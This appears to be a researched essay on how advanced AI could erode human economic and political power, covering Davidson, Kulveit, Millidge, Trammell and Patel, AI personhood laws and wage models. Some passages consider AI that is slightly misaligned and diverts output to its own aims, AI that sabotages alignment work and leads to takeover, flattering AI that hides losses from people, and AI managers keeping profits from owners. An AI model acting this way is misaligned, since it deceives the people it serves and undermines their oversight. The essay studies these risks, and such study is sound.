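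Jedlička argues that resistance to AI starts with what people believe is happening. A sound bank will fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Likewise, whether AI caused a round of layoffs may matter less than whether the public blames AI for it. People could therefore turn against AI while employers still need most of them. He defines the "social singularity" as the point at which such expectations become strong enough to redirect AI, possibly before it has done what people fear.

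Beliefs change events when people organise around them. The Luddites, English textile workers who opposed power looms, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rural rioters attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived, so the riots show that disruptive machines provoke organised resistance but are poor evidence that it succeeds. He thinks today's workers may be better placed, because many of those whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, and he cites the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. But he also expects people who work for AI companies or supply them to oppose these workers, because they would share an interest in expanding AI and have the money and political connections to defend it.

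In his railway example, politics and war shaped a technical choice. Early British railway companies laid tracks of different widths, so trains could not pass from one network to another, and the companies fought over whose width should prevail. Parliament settled this with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible widths before the Civil War, and the Union's victory sped up the adoption of a common one. But Parliament was choosing between kinds of railway, not whether to have railways at all, so the case is better evidence that politics can shape a technology than that it can restrain one.

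Jedlička expects countries to make different choices about AI. The European Union, with its tradition of protecting workers, may absorb job losses better than the United States, and China's Communist Party can control how firms deploy AI. If marginalisation spread unevenly, people in some countries could see it happen elsewhere and act before it reached them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a country that held back on AI would lose ground to those that did not.

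Pushback may also fail because strikes would lose their force if AI did the work. The Luddites lost, but later workers won better pay and conditions, partly because factories could not run without them. Automation can at first make the remaining workers more powerful. If a port replaces 1,000 dockers with cranes that 50 technicians maintain, a walkout by the 50 can stop every ship. But the technicians may well use that power to raise their own pay, and they lose it once machines do the maintenance too. Protesters could still vote, sue or block the gates, but they would then depend on the state's willingness to respond.

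Jedlička does not claim that opposition would succeed. A government that suppresses a revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades. Past societies often corrected course in time, but he warns that this may reflect luck, and that AI with greater mental powers than people could disrupt such corrections. He also allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for mostly assuming that security forces using AI would contain a revolt, but he leaves the question of when a revolt would succeed to future research. His argument therefore adds to the range of possible futures without showing that the better ones are more likely.

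### Institutions that would have to change

People can expect institutions to keep humanity in charge and still want to reform them. Kapoor and colleagues chart opinions about AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles to that transformation. Many chief executives of AI companies take only the power seriously, and so do some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing AI's progress as the main protection. Others take only the obstacles seriously, treating existing professions and rules as fixed and demanding that AI fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. They call AI transformative and regard institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform.

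Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulations and safety risks. They also ask how to make testing faster, for instance with computer simulations, which could bring cures sooner. The argument from slow adoption relies on delays to give society time to adjust, but reformers have good reasons to remove some of those delays, so nobody can count on them to last.

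Sanders and Schneier are more pessimistic about existing institutions in *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems* (2026). They agree that building AI into businesses and governments will take years if not decades, but they argue that today's social and economic systems are already failing to make the technology serve the public. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2026), the economic historian and Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr also worries less about AI than about the social and political institutions around it.

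Narayanan and Kapoor share some of this concern. Their main proposal is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. It includes protecting the free press and fair labour markets, and making powerful AI widely available so that a few companies do not control it. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, the most important harms will come from people and organisations using it to advance their own interests. They list rising inequality, mass surveillance, democratic decline and the concentration of power, and consider these extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

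## The view that a few owners would end up in control

Even if competition made most people unnecessary, the people who owned the machines could still hold power. Tom Davidson (2025) therefore argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that power becoming concentrated is a more likely danger than everyone losing it. Davidson, who studies the risk of AI-assisted coups, calls his notes very rough. He accepts that AI may end wages, but thinks the convincing versions of Kulveit and colleagues' thesis either require misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge.

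### Where the income would go

If AI systems, like tractors, earn no wages, all income comes from capital. People own the capital, so they receive all of that income, even if nobody works.

AI systems might instead earn wages, but Davidson expects competition to push those wages down to subsistence, which for an AI system means the cost of its compute and electricity. Suppose an AI worker earns $10 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Investors can profit by building more chips and running more copies, and the extra copies drive the wage down towards $1. The economist Thomas Malthus reasoned the same way about human populations, but factories can make chips much faster than families can raise children. The AI workers would have almost nothing left to save, so they would earn far less from capital than people would.

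Wages for AI might also stay well above running costs, for example if chips remain scarce. In that case, Davidson argues, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 percent and give the money to people.

The last step requires a government able and willing to tax. The other three require only markets and laws that treat machines as property, and none of them spreads the income widely. Davidson expects only a small fraction of people to own much capital, so he predicts concentrated wealth rather than general comfort.

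### Why a few leaders might keep control

Kulveit and colleagues think competition could trap even powerful people. Davidson asks how this would happen to the presidents of the United States and China, the heads of the leading AI companies, and others like them, of whom he counts only dozens. He argues that if their AI were aligned, they could ask it where their decisions were leading, and it would tell them they were about to lose everything. They would then have a strong selfish reason to make a deal.

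Davidson compares the leaders' position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each of two rivals gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. When they face each other repeatedly, each can punish the other for racing by racing in the next round, so restraint can last. Davidson expects AI to help leaders negotiate. At worst, he suggests, they could sit in a bunker while their AI systems competed, and later take control of whatever those systems had won.

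Power could become concentrated in this way without a coup if owners and officials let markets run while everyone else lost wages and influence. Davidson still worries more about coups, because they would concentrate power further and leave less time to respond.

He thinks all people could conceivably lose power even if developers had solved the technical problem of alignment, but he guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He based this guess on a couple of days' thought and gives no probability for either side of the comparison.

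### The opposing case at its most convincing

The argument about leaders depends on there being few of them, so Davidson tried to build the strongest case against it by imagining many. In his scenario, about 20 companies develop leading AI models, several blocs of countries compete, and hundreds of firms adapt the models for customers. The AI systems don't seek power, but they are somewhat misaligned. Anyone who wants to keep up has to use systems that spend more than 99 percent of what they produce on their own aims and return only the rest.

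People adjust their beliefs to suit what they are doing, deciding that AI deserves to inherit the future or that the world in 20 years is not their concern. Most prefer AI that plays down what is being lost, and companies supply it. A minority objects, but its members start fewer AI companies and own a shrinking share of the economy.

This world has hundreds of leaders, and they distrust one another. They do not expect to die, so they have less reason to make sacrifices for a deal. They also have trouble checking each other's promises. Before one country's AI could trust another's, it would have to inspect the other's code and training data, and no country would open these to a foreign AI that it had not already inspected.

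Davidson finds this scenario coherent but doubts that culture would change so much. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because people would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. Those systems would either solve the problem or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, and sabotage would bring back the more familiar danger of an AI takeover.

He then considered a version of the story in which alignment is solved. In this version, companies know how to build truthful AI but sell flattering AI, because customers like it and the truth makes the companies look bad. Eventually even their own executives hear no warnings. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but did not consider it a large risk. Firms need the truth wherever they can check the answers, and an executive who wanted honest advice could keep a truthful model for internal use.

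### Kulveit's reply

Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in the comments on Davidson's post that the dispute comes partly from the two sides defining alignment differently. He would call an AI aligned if it did what its developer wanted and approved of, and handled conflicts between those wishes without doing anything egregiously bad. He thinks all people could lose power even if AI were aligned in this sense.

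Kulveit doubts this view mainly because people can keep formal power after losing real power. British kings once had a large say in customs duties and could spend the proceeds. The tax office still collects money in the King's name, but he has almost no say in what happens to it. Shareholders and presidents could likewise keep their titles while AI systems loyal to the company or the state made the decisions. Kulveit rejects the idea that a few dozen people control today's great powers and corporations, because the people nominally in charge often serve the institution more than it serves them. If government AI obeyed the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects officials and citizens to fight that.

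Davidson asked why officials would not see this coming and change the AI's instructions. Another commenter pointed out that English kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. The British case shows that rulers can keep their title after losing their power, but it is poor evidence that they fail to notice the loss. The power also passed to other people, which fits Davidson's prediction better than Kulveit's.

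Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about culture. Davidson expects people with money to decide what culture AI produces, because they are the customers. Kulveit objects that culture shapes what customers want. He gives the example of anonymous Twitter accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have very little money but influence right-wing debate in the United States, including the views of some of its richest participants.

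Kulveit also argues that property and taxes depend on the state, so people who lived on income from either would depend on the state more than workers do. Davidson replies that property already depends completely on the state. That is true, but losing property would do more harm to people who lived entirely on dividends, because they could not earn a wage as a nurse who loses her savings can now.

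### Whether ownership would protect the owners

Kulveit relied for the economic side of his reply on Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which compares people living off the work of machines to landed aristocrats, as Duvenaud also does. Millidge notes that industry needed huge investments and that the aristocrats had the most to invest, yet they became a minor force within 100 to 200 years, even in countries that had no revolution. Millidge gives five reasons to expect the same decline for people who live off the work of machines.

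The most valuable kind of capital changes over time. Factories and railways earned more than farmland, and people who started with little built them and became richer than the landowners. AI may similarly create new forms of capital that today's owners do not hold.

Millidge's second reason is that investors cannot solve this by owning a slice of everything, as an index fund tries to, because they cannot buy shares in companies that do not exist yet or in most start-ups. Some of the fastest-growing firms also need little outside money, so their founders keep most of the gains.

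His third reason is that owners cannot charge each user of their capital the most that user would pay. Suppose a landowner rents a field to a manufacturer for $1,000 a year, the going rate for farmland, and the manufacturer makes $20,000 a year from it. The landowner knows farming but not manufacturing and has to compete with other landowners, so the manufacturer keeps nearly all the gain. Millidge expects independent AI systems to build up capital from such gains, even if people own everything at first.

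Fourth, small losses compound. If the original owners let 1 percent of the economy's value pass to newcomers in each round of growth, their share halves after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value. If they kept only half in each round, they would have less than 1 percent after seven rounds.

Finally, owners often have little control over managers, who know the business and can give it their full attention. An investor with shares in thousands of companies has little reason to study any of them. AI managers that were faster and better informed than any person would be even harder for owners to control.

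Critics of this last reason point to shareholders today. Most do not know what their companies do from day to day, and many chief executives do not understand much of what goes on below them, but shareholders still receive the profits and can spend them as they like. For all owners to lose that money, something besides their ignorance would have to go wrong, such as managers refusing to pay out profits when nobody could dismiss them.

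The other four reasons show that old owners can lose out to new ones. In the Industrial Revolution the new owners were still people, manufacturers who became rich as dukes declined. For humanity as a whole to lose its share, AI systems would have to keep what they gained. Millidge assumes they would when he writes about independent AI agents, but he concedes that there is little direct economic incentive to build such agents, because customers would rather have AI that follows instructions. He proposes preventing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. Without such populations, his argument mostly supports Davidson, because it explains how fortunes could move to a new and possibly smaller group of people.

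Millidge expects relative disempowerment, with living standards well above today's. He thinks the change would take decades or centuries, and that people's political power on Earth would last longer than their economic power. A reader commenting on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that a peaceful loss of power need not be bad, if one regards AI agents as deserving heirs, like children.

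### Who owns capital now

If income moves from workers to owners, who the owners are now matters a great deal. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that in 2023 the wealthiest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of the public company shares held by households. The next 9 percent owned 39 percent, the next 40 percent owned 6 percent, and the bottom half owned 1 percent. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans held no shares.

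If automated companies paid out $10 million a year in a town of 100 households with the same pattern, the richest household would get $5.4 million. The next nine would get about $433,000 each, the next 40 would get $15,000 each, and the remaining 50 would get an average of $2,000. If these households had lived on wages before, half the town could no longer pay for food and housing without help, even though the average income would be $100,000.

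Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and at least about 0.9 for share ownership. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

Owning a home would not help much. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or computers, and most of its value is not in the land. The median American house costs as much as more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so a general rise in land prices would do little for most homeowners.

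### Whether the gap would keep growing

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become more and more concentrated unless wars, spendthrift heirs or governments interrupt the process. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Hammers lose value when there aren't enough workers to use them, and workers with plenty of hammers earn more, so accumulating capital raised wages and limited the returns on it. Robots that can work without people would remove that limit, and Trammell and Patel conclude that Piketty's argument would then hold.

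*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an earlier argument that AI would freeze inequality. Everyone would have an equally good AI adviser and earn the same return, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate. Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen, because the rich tend to save more and can make investments that others cannot, such as in private companies. These companies held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19 percent by 2025, and much of the new wealth from AI was in them. Small differences in returns compound, so an investor who earns 10 percent a year will have about four times as much after 50 years as one who earns 7 percent, if both start with the same amount and reinvest everything.

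At present, new fortunes displace old ones because a founder with a good idea can become richer than an heir. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when AI systems found the companies, because the gains would go to whoever owned the AI. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. Poor countries could no longer catch up by importing machines for workers who have few. They argue that nearly everything would eventually belong to those who started richest, saved most and invested for the very long run.

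In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz responds that this conclusion assumes too much. He accepts that it follows from its premises, but notes that these include that people will remain the main owners of capital and that governments will respect their claims indefinitely. He expects that if AI systems could own capital, they would end up with all of it, because the best investors would be AI systems investing for themselves. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law in such a world to waving a card marked "I OWN YOU" at the sea. The same criticism also applies to Davidson's first step.

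The technology analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, finds it odd that AI could become so capable and still be subject to the property law of 2025. He also asks why ownership would matter if robots could satisfy everyone's material wants. Robots could do so only if their owners or the state allowed it, and people with nothing to sell could not force them to. Mowshowitz likewise thinks inequality would be acceptable if everyone had plenty and political life was stable. He gives more weight to the fear that the rich would use their wealth to gain political power.

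Trammell and Patel propose a progressive tax on capital, applied worldwide because capital can move between countries. They consider an investor who has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5 percent a year, the low-tax country takes most of a decade to reach twice as much of the investor's capital as the other. At 100 percent, it takes less than a year. A very productive automated economy would therefore be harder for one country to tax on its own.

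Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that even a worldwide tax could hurt workers. Without a tax, savers who want a 5 percent return will pay for a machine that earns 5 percent, but if a tax takes half the return, the machine must earn at least 10 percent. Investors therefore build fewer machines, and the workers who would have used them produce and earn less. Albrecht also thinks wages would reach zero only under extreme conditions, so he expects workers to have something to lose for a long time. Mowshowitz answers that a government can give the tax revenue to workers. Whether they gain overall depends on how much investment falls. Albrecht's objection is strongest during the transition, while people still earn wages that could fall.

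### Whether an AI could own property

Much of this dispute depends on who can legally own property and run companies. AI systems cannot currently own shares or land in their own names, and Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires company directors to be human. But a company can own property, and the law does not stop its directors from following an AI system's advice on everything.

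*How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company, the A-corp, which AI systems could run openly but identifiable people would have to own. The company would hold property, sign contracts and answer lawsuits in its own name. Its owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited powers to other AI systems. Courts would recognise only decisions that carried the certificate, so they could trace each one to a human owner. The article argues for such companies partly because an AI system with assets to lose would have a reason to obey the law.

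Davidson sets a condition for companies staffed only by AI, at least until there is strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned, and human ownership would meet it. But the proposal relies on AI managers guarding the company's money and compute because they need both for their own goals. A dividend would take away some of the resources they were trying to keep. An owner who could replace the managers could still insist on one, so the value of ownership would depend more on that power than on legal title.

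Several American states are moving to deny AI legal personhood, the ability to hold legal rights and duties, which companies also have. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states since 2022 that deny AI personhood, declare that it is not conscious or contain related provisions. Four have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Idaho's law was the country's first. It took effect in July 2022 and also denies personhood to animals and inanimate objects. In March 2026 Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a proposal by the state representative Adrielle Camuel that would also stop people from using AI to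 avoid criminal liability.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood. According to the text quoted in the commentary *Ohio House Bill 469*, an AI system could not own land, bank accounts or digital assets, and anything it produced or managed would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The commentary also raises the question of what would happen to a company from another state that allowed AI directors.

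The sponsors of these laws are mostly motivated by a wish to keep companies from blaming software for accidents, or by religious beliefs about what makes a person, more than by fear of marginalisation. The Regulatory Review criticises the bills for having no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing the science. Still, a rule like Ohio's would block the most direct way for AI systems to accumulate wealth, unless other jurisdictions allowed it. It would not help people who own no AI, because it assigns everything the systems produce to those who develop or use them.

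### Public wealth funds

Governments could respond by spreading ownership of capital. Davidson suggests taxing AI, giving everyone some of the money, and legally requiring them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have their own income and would not depend on a new decision to redistribute each year. Trammell and Patel also want to spread capital, not just income, because owning capital brings power. They suggest that a limit on spending might be necessary, since a household that sold its shares would have no wages to buy new ones.

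A public wealth fund does this collectively by buying shares and other assets for the whole population, and it can pay each person part of the return. In the earlier example, AI has cut wages to $20 billion of the country's $100 billion income, and 1 million of the 10 million households own all the capital. If a public fund acquired a quarter of that capital, it would receive $20 billion a year, or $2,000 for each household. The total income of the 9 million households without capital of their own would rise from $18 billion to $36 billion, still less than the $54 billion they earned before automation.

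Alaska has paid a dividend of this kind since 1982. Its Permanent Fund invests part of the state's income from oil and other minerals, and in mid-2024 it held about $80 billion, or a little over $100,000 per resident. The dividend was $3,284 per person in 2022 and $1,312 in 2023, a useful supplement to a wage but far too little to replace one.

The payments also depend on politicians. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money set aside for the dividend, and each resident received $1,022. The Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto the following year. Alaskans have no individual shares in the fund that they could sell or vote with, so those who objected had to sue or wait for an election.

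## Whether human work would keep its value

If people could still sell their work at a good price after machines became better at everything, they would have an income no matter who owned the machines. Economists have a reason to think this is possible, because comparative advantage applies even to someone who is worse than a machine at every task.

### Why a worse worker can still be worth hiring

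Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 20 reports or, by directing a robot, clean 10 rooms. A person can write one report or clean 5 rooms. A company needs 5 clean rooms and otherwise wants as many reports as it can get. Without the person, the AI spends half an hour cleaning and has time to write only 10 reports. If the company hires the person to clean, the AI can write for the whole hour and finish 20. The company gains 10 reports, so it could pay the person up to the value of 10 reports. The person should accept anything above the value of the one report he could have written in that hour.

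An hour of the person's cleaning saves the company half an hour of machine time. That saving is worth $20 if machine time rents for $40 an hour, but only $1 if it rents for $2, and the company would pay the person no more than that. Comparative advantage means that both sides can gain by trading, but the person's pay depends on the price of machine time.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted on his blog Noahpinion in 2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith thinks pay for human work could stay high because there will always be a limited amount of compute. In his example, a given amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times as productive as the human doctor, but an hour of medicine would produce $1,000 less than an hour of engineering. The compute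 is therefore used for engineering, and the human doctor keeps her job.

Readers objected that compute would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that a society with more AI would be richer and would find more valuable uses for it, so the value lost by diverting AI to ordinary jobs would rise without limit. If income per person reached $10 million, he suggested, rich customers would readily pay $300 for a haircut.

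His example works only while the compute is worth more than $1,000 in its best use. Engineers would presumably take on the most valuable projects first, so each new data centre would work on something less valuable. If the price of that compute fell to $500, clinics could afford AI doctors. If patients valued one AI appointment as much as five with a person, the human doctor could charge at most a fifth of $500, or $100.

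Trade can therefore keep people employed without protecting their pay. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) simulates a market in which all fourteen people still have work after AI firms enter, but specialists' wages fall by 30 percent and coordinators' wages by 46 percent. The extra output also lowers prices, which offsets some of the workers' loss.

### Restrepo's model

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would determine wages in the long run if developers achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the world's compute kept growing without limit. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every economically valuable kind of work with a finite amount of compute, though some jobs might take so much compute that nobody bothers to automate them.

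In the model, people and machines can both do any kind of work:

work done = human labour + (compute ÷ α)

Each kind of work has its own α, the amount of compute that does as much of that work as one person. If α is 10 for bookkeeping, then two bookkeepers and 30 units of compute do the work of five bookkeepers. For physical work, compute includes the energy that machines use.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. The economy needs ever more bottleneck work to keep growing. If the supply of this work stopped increasing, either growth would stop or the work's price would rise without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows, without becoming enormously expensive. He suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics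 as examples.

Machines could take over most bottleneck work even where people have a comparative advantage in it. Suppose each unit of output needs one unit of electricity and one repair, and that at first machines produce all the electricity and people do all the repairs. If people can manage 100 repairs, output cannot exceed 100. Once machines can produce 10,000 units of electricity, 9,900 of them are useless, and the machines' owners gain by moving some compute into repairs. As compute keeps growing, machines end up doing nearly all the repairs. People can still do some, but the number they can manage no longer limits output.

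This is consistent with the theory of trade. The nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo popularised comparative advantage with an example of two countries and two goods, which implies only that at least one country specialises. When a very large country trades with a tiny one, the large country makes both goods and its costs determine their relative price. In Restrepo's model, AI comes to play the role of the large country.

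Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, the formula for output becomes simple. Leaving aside any supplementary work that only people do, it is:

output = A × (machine compute + human compute)

Human compute is the compute needed to replace everyone's work, and A is the extra output from one more unit of compute. Restrepo adds a separate term for supplementary work that people still do, and shows that this term must be smaller than what the equivalent compute would produce.

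In Restrepo's long run, output depends on the sum of machine and human compute, so a new data centre adds to output without making any worker more productive. By contrast, more trucks make drivers more valuable today, because a truck delivers nothing without a driver and a driver delivers very little without a truck. If machine compute were 99 units and human compute were 1, output would fall by only 1 percent if everyone stopped working, which is what his title means. He points out that today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working.

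The formula also caps wages. If the compute that could replace an accountant rents for $30 an hour, no employer has a reason to pay her more than $30. Her wage does not fall to zero, because the compute has other uses and somebody has to pay for it. The cap applies even to supplementary work that only people still do. If $20 of compute an hour could replace a waiter, restaurants would employ waiters only as long as they earned less than that. Restrepo thinks much of today's work might survive, but its pay could not keep up with economic growth. His result also conflicts with Smith's reply to his readers, because in Restrepo's basic model the value of a unit of compute settles at A and does not rise without limit.

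### How small labour's share could become

The same formula limits the labour share:

labour share ≤ human compute ÷ (machine compute + human compute)

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. At 10¹⁷ each, 8 billion people could perform nearly 10²⁷. Machines have about a millionth of that capacity today, so the formula doesn't yet limit anything. The table shows what pay and output would be, in units of total pay, once machines could do all the bottleneck work, if the value of a unit of compute stayed the same.

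| Machine compute (operations a second) | Total pay | Total output | Highest labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 10²⁸ | 1 | 11 | 9% |
| 10²⁹ | 1 | 101 | 1% |

Workers in the last row earn exactly as much as those in the first. Their share has almost vanished because everything else has grown.

The world's compute would have to double about 20 times to reach 10²⁷, which would match human compute, and about 7 more times to reach 10²⁹, which would reduce labour's maximum share from half to 1 percent. If compute doubled every year, the first step would take about 20 years and the second about 7. Using the lowest or highest estimate of the brain's compute would move these dates by only three or four years at that rate. But an AI system might need far more or far less compute than a brain to do the same job, and that could move the dates much further.

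Wages could rise even as their share of output disappeared. Restrepo extends the model to scientific research, which machines also take over, and the resulting technology makes both people and machines more productive. If technology improves with the square root of compute, one possibility his formula allows, then wages in ordinary production grow about tenfold when machine compute grows a hundredfold, from 10²⁷ to 10²⁹. But output grows about 500-fold, so labour's share still falls to about 1 percent. People who lived on their wages would be much richer than before, but still relatively disempowered.

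### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it. To prove this, he imagines a small, representative group of workers leaving for a zone without AI, where they would produce what such workers produced before AGI. The rest of the economy would lose what they had been adding to output, which in a competitive market equals their pay. If they produced more in the zone than they had been paid outside it, their move would raise total output. In a perfectly competitive economy, no such move could raise output, so their pay must already be at least as high as what they would produce in the zone.

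This proof compares the future with an economy that has no compute at all. In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) write that it is unclear whether workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows how automation might first raise wages and then lower them. In its model, work consists of many small tasks, and machines take over the ones that need the least compute first. The economy needs all the tasks, so when machines do some of them cheaply, people's work on the rest becomes more valuable. But displaced workers move into the remaining tasks and compete with the people already there. Wages rise at first because the gain in value outweighs the added competition, but they fall once the competition has the larger effect. Eventually people are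 no longer scarce, and an hour of their work earns only as much as the machine that could replace it.

Labour stops being scarce when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches K ÷ (K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, measured in units that do equal amounts of work. If the two are equal, this happens when machines can do half of all tasks. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, it happens at about 91 percent. In one example with that ratio, wages climb steeply until machines can do a little over 80 percent of tasks and then fall by about 85 percent, so fast-rising wages are poor evidence that people's work will keep its value.

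Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. In the first, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and wages rise roughly in line with output, which grows by about 2 percent a year. In the second, machines can do every task after 20 years, and wages rise slightly before collapsing. In the third, they can do so after 5 years, and wages collapse after about 3. In the fourth, a burst of automation stops short of the hardest tasks. Wages collapse, but investors keep building machines, and by about the ninth year there is so much capital that workers become scarce again and their wages recover.

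With Korinek and Suh's starting values, wages after a collapse would end up at about 36 percent of their initial level if nothing else about technology improved. That is also the wage in their model when machines do no work. This is consistent with Restrepo's proof, since workers end up no worse off than they would be without any automation, though much worse off than when the simulation began. If AI also speeds up research, wages can rise again after the collapse.

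Governments could try to prevent the collapse by slowing automation. In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would begin to slow automation in year 14. Wages would then keep growing. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all the output it could have had.

The losses could be gradual or sudden, depending on what is holding automation back. If firms know how to automate a job but lack the chips, Restrepo expects them to do it gradually as compute becomes cheaper. If they have plenty of chips but need a better method, people with a skill that machines still lack can earn very high wages, then lose the premium as soon as the method arrives. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, compares this to the building trades in the United States, where data centre construction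 has helped some electricians earn $260,000 a year.

A newer paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), models only the years to 2030 and leaves out rapid advances in robotics. In the most extreme of its three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent. Workers as a whole earn nearly as much as they would without AI, since 45 percent of 132 is about 59, compared with 60 percent of 100. But wages in management, professional, sales and office jobs are 11.5 percent lower than without AI, while wages in all other jobs are 34 percent higher. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios.

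### If compute, land or competition is different

The long run that Restrepo describes may be far off. Thompson and colleagues point out that the annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. The specialised chips that run AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Thompson and colleagues also cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks that computer vision could already do, such as checking products by eye, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year.

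Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips. Thompson and colleagues estimate that algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute. If similar gains let AI systems do people's jobs with fewer operations, human compute would shrink, and labour's maximum share would fall just as if the world had built more chips. A slowdown would therefore protect workers permanently only if progress in both chips and algorithms stopped before machines could do the bottleneck work cheaply.

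Scarce land, energy or minerals would make matters worse for workers. Korinek and Suh reran their mildest scenario with a natural resource that is in fixed supply and earns 10 percent of all income. Wages peaked after about 10 years and labour stopped being scarce after 25, even though there were always tasks that machines could not do. The fixed supply limited how much capital was worth building, and labour stays scarce only when capital is plentiful relative to it.

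Restrepo's proof also fails if land is scarce. The workers in his zone without AI would need fields and power, and AI companies might outbid them for both. Restrepo accepts this, but expects AI to help expand the supply of energy and usable land. He adds that wages and income from land together would still rise. Even so, a farmer who rents her land rather than owning it could face a lower wage and a higher rent.

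Restrepo assumes perfect competition too, so every worker receives what her work adds to output. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could gain so much political power that workers would receive less than that. A monopoly over compute would rent out less of it at a higher price, which would make people more valuable as substitutes but also raise the price of everything that AI produces.

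### Work that people want a person to do

The cap on wages disappears if customers insist that a human do the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, in which spectators pay to see people struggle and achieve something. A robot that ran faster than any sprinter would not put sprinters out of work. People still follow human chess tournaments, although programs have been able to beat the world champion since the 1990s.

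Restrepo doubts that the human touch protects many jobs. He asks readers to imagine an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour. He suggests that few parents would keep a sick child from a much better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. In his model, enough extra compute can make up for that lack.

The effect on wages depends on what form the preference for human work takes. Suppose households always spend a fifth of their income on things that only a person can provide. If a country's income grows from $100 billion to $1 trillion, the people who provide them earn $200 billion instead of $20 billion, and labour's share of income never falls below 20 percent. But suppose instead that customers will pay at most three times the price of the machine's version. If a machine cuts hair for $5, a human barber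 cannot charge more than $15, however rich the customers become.

Thompson and colleagues note that as people get richer, they spend a growing fraction of their income on health care, education and entertainment. This is weak evidence for the first possibility, because most of these services have needed people until now, whether or not customers cared who provided them. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) gives a more direct example. Starbucks tried running its cafes with more automation and fewer workers, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive gave some of the credit to handwritten notes on cups, but also to ceramic cups and comfortable seats, which don't need a barista. This shows that customers valued something besides the coffee, but not how much extra they would pay for a human over an excellent robot.

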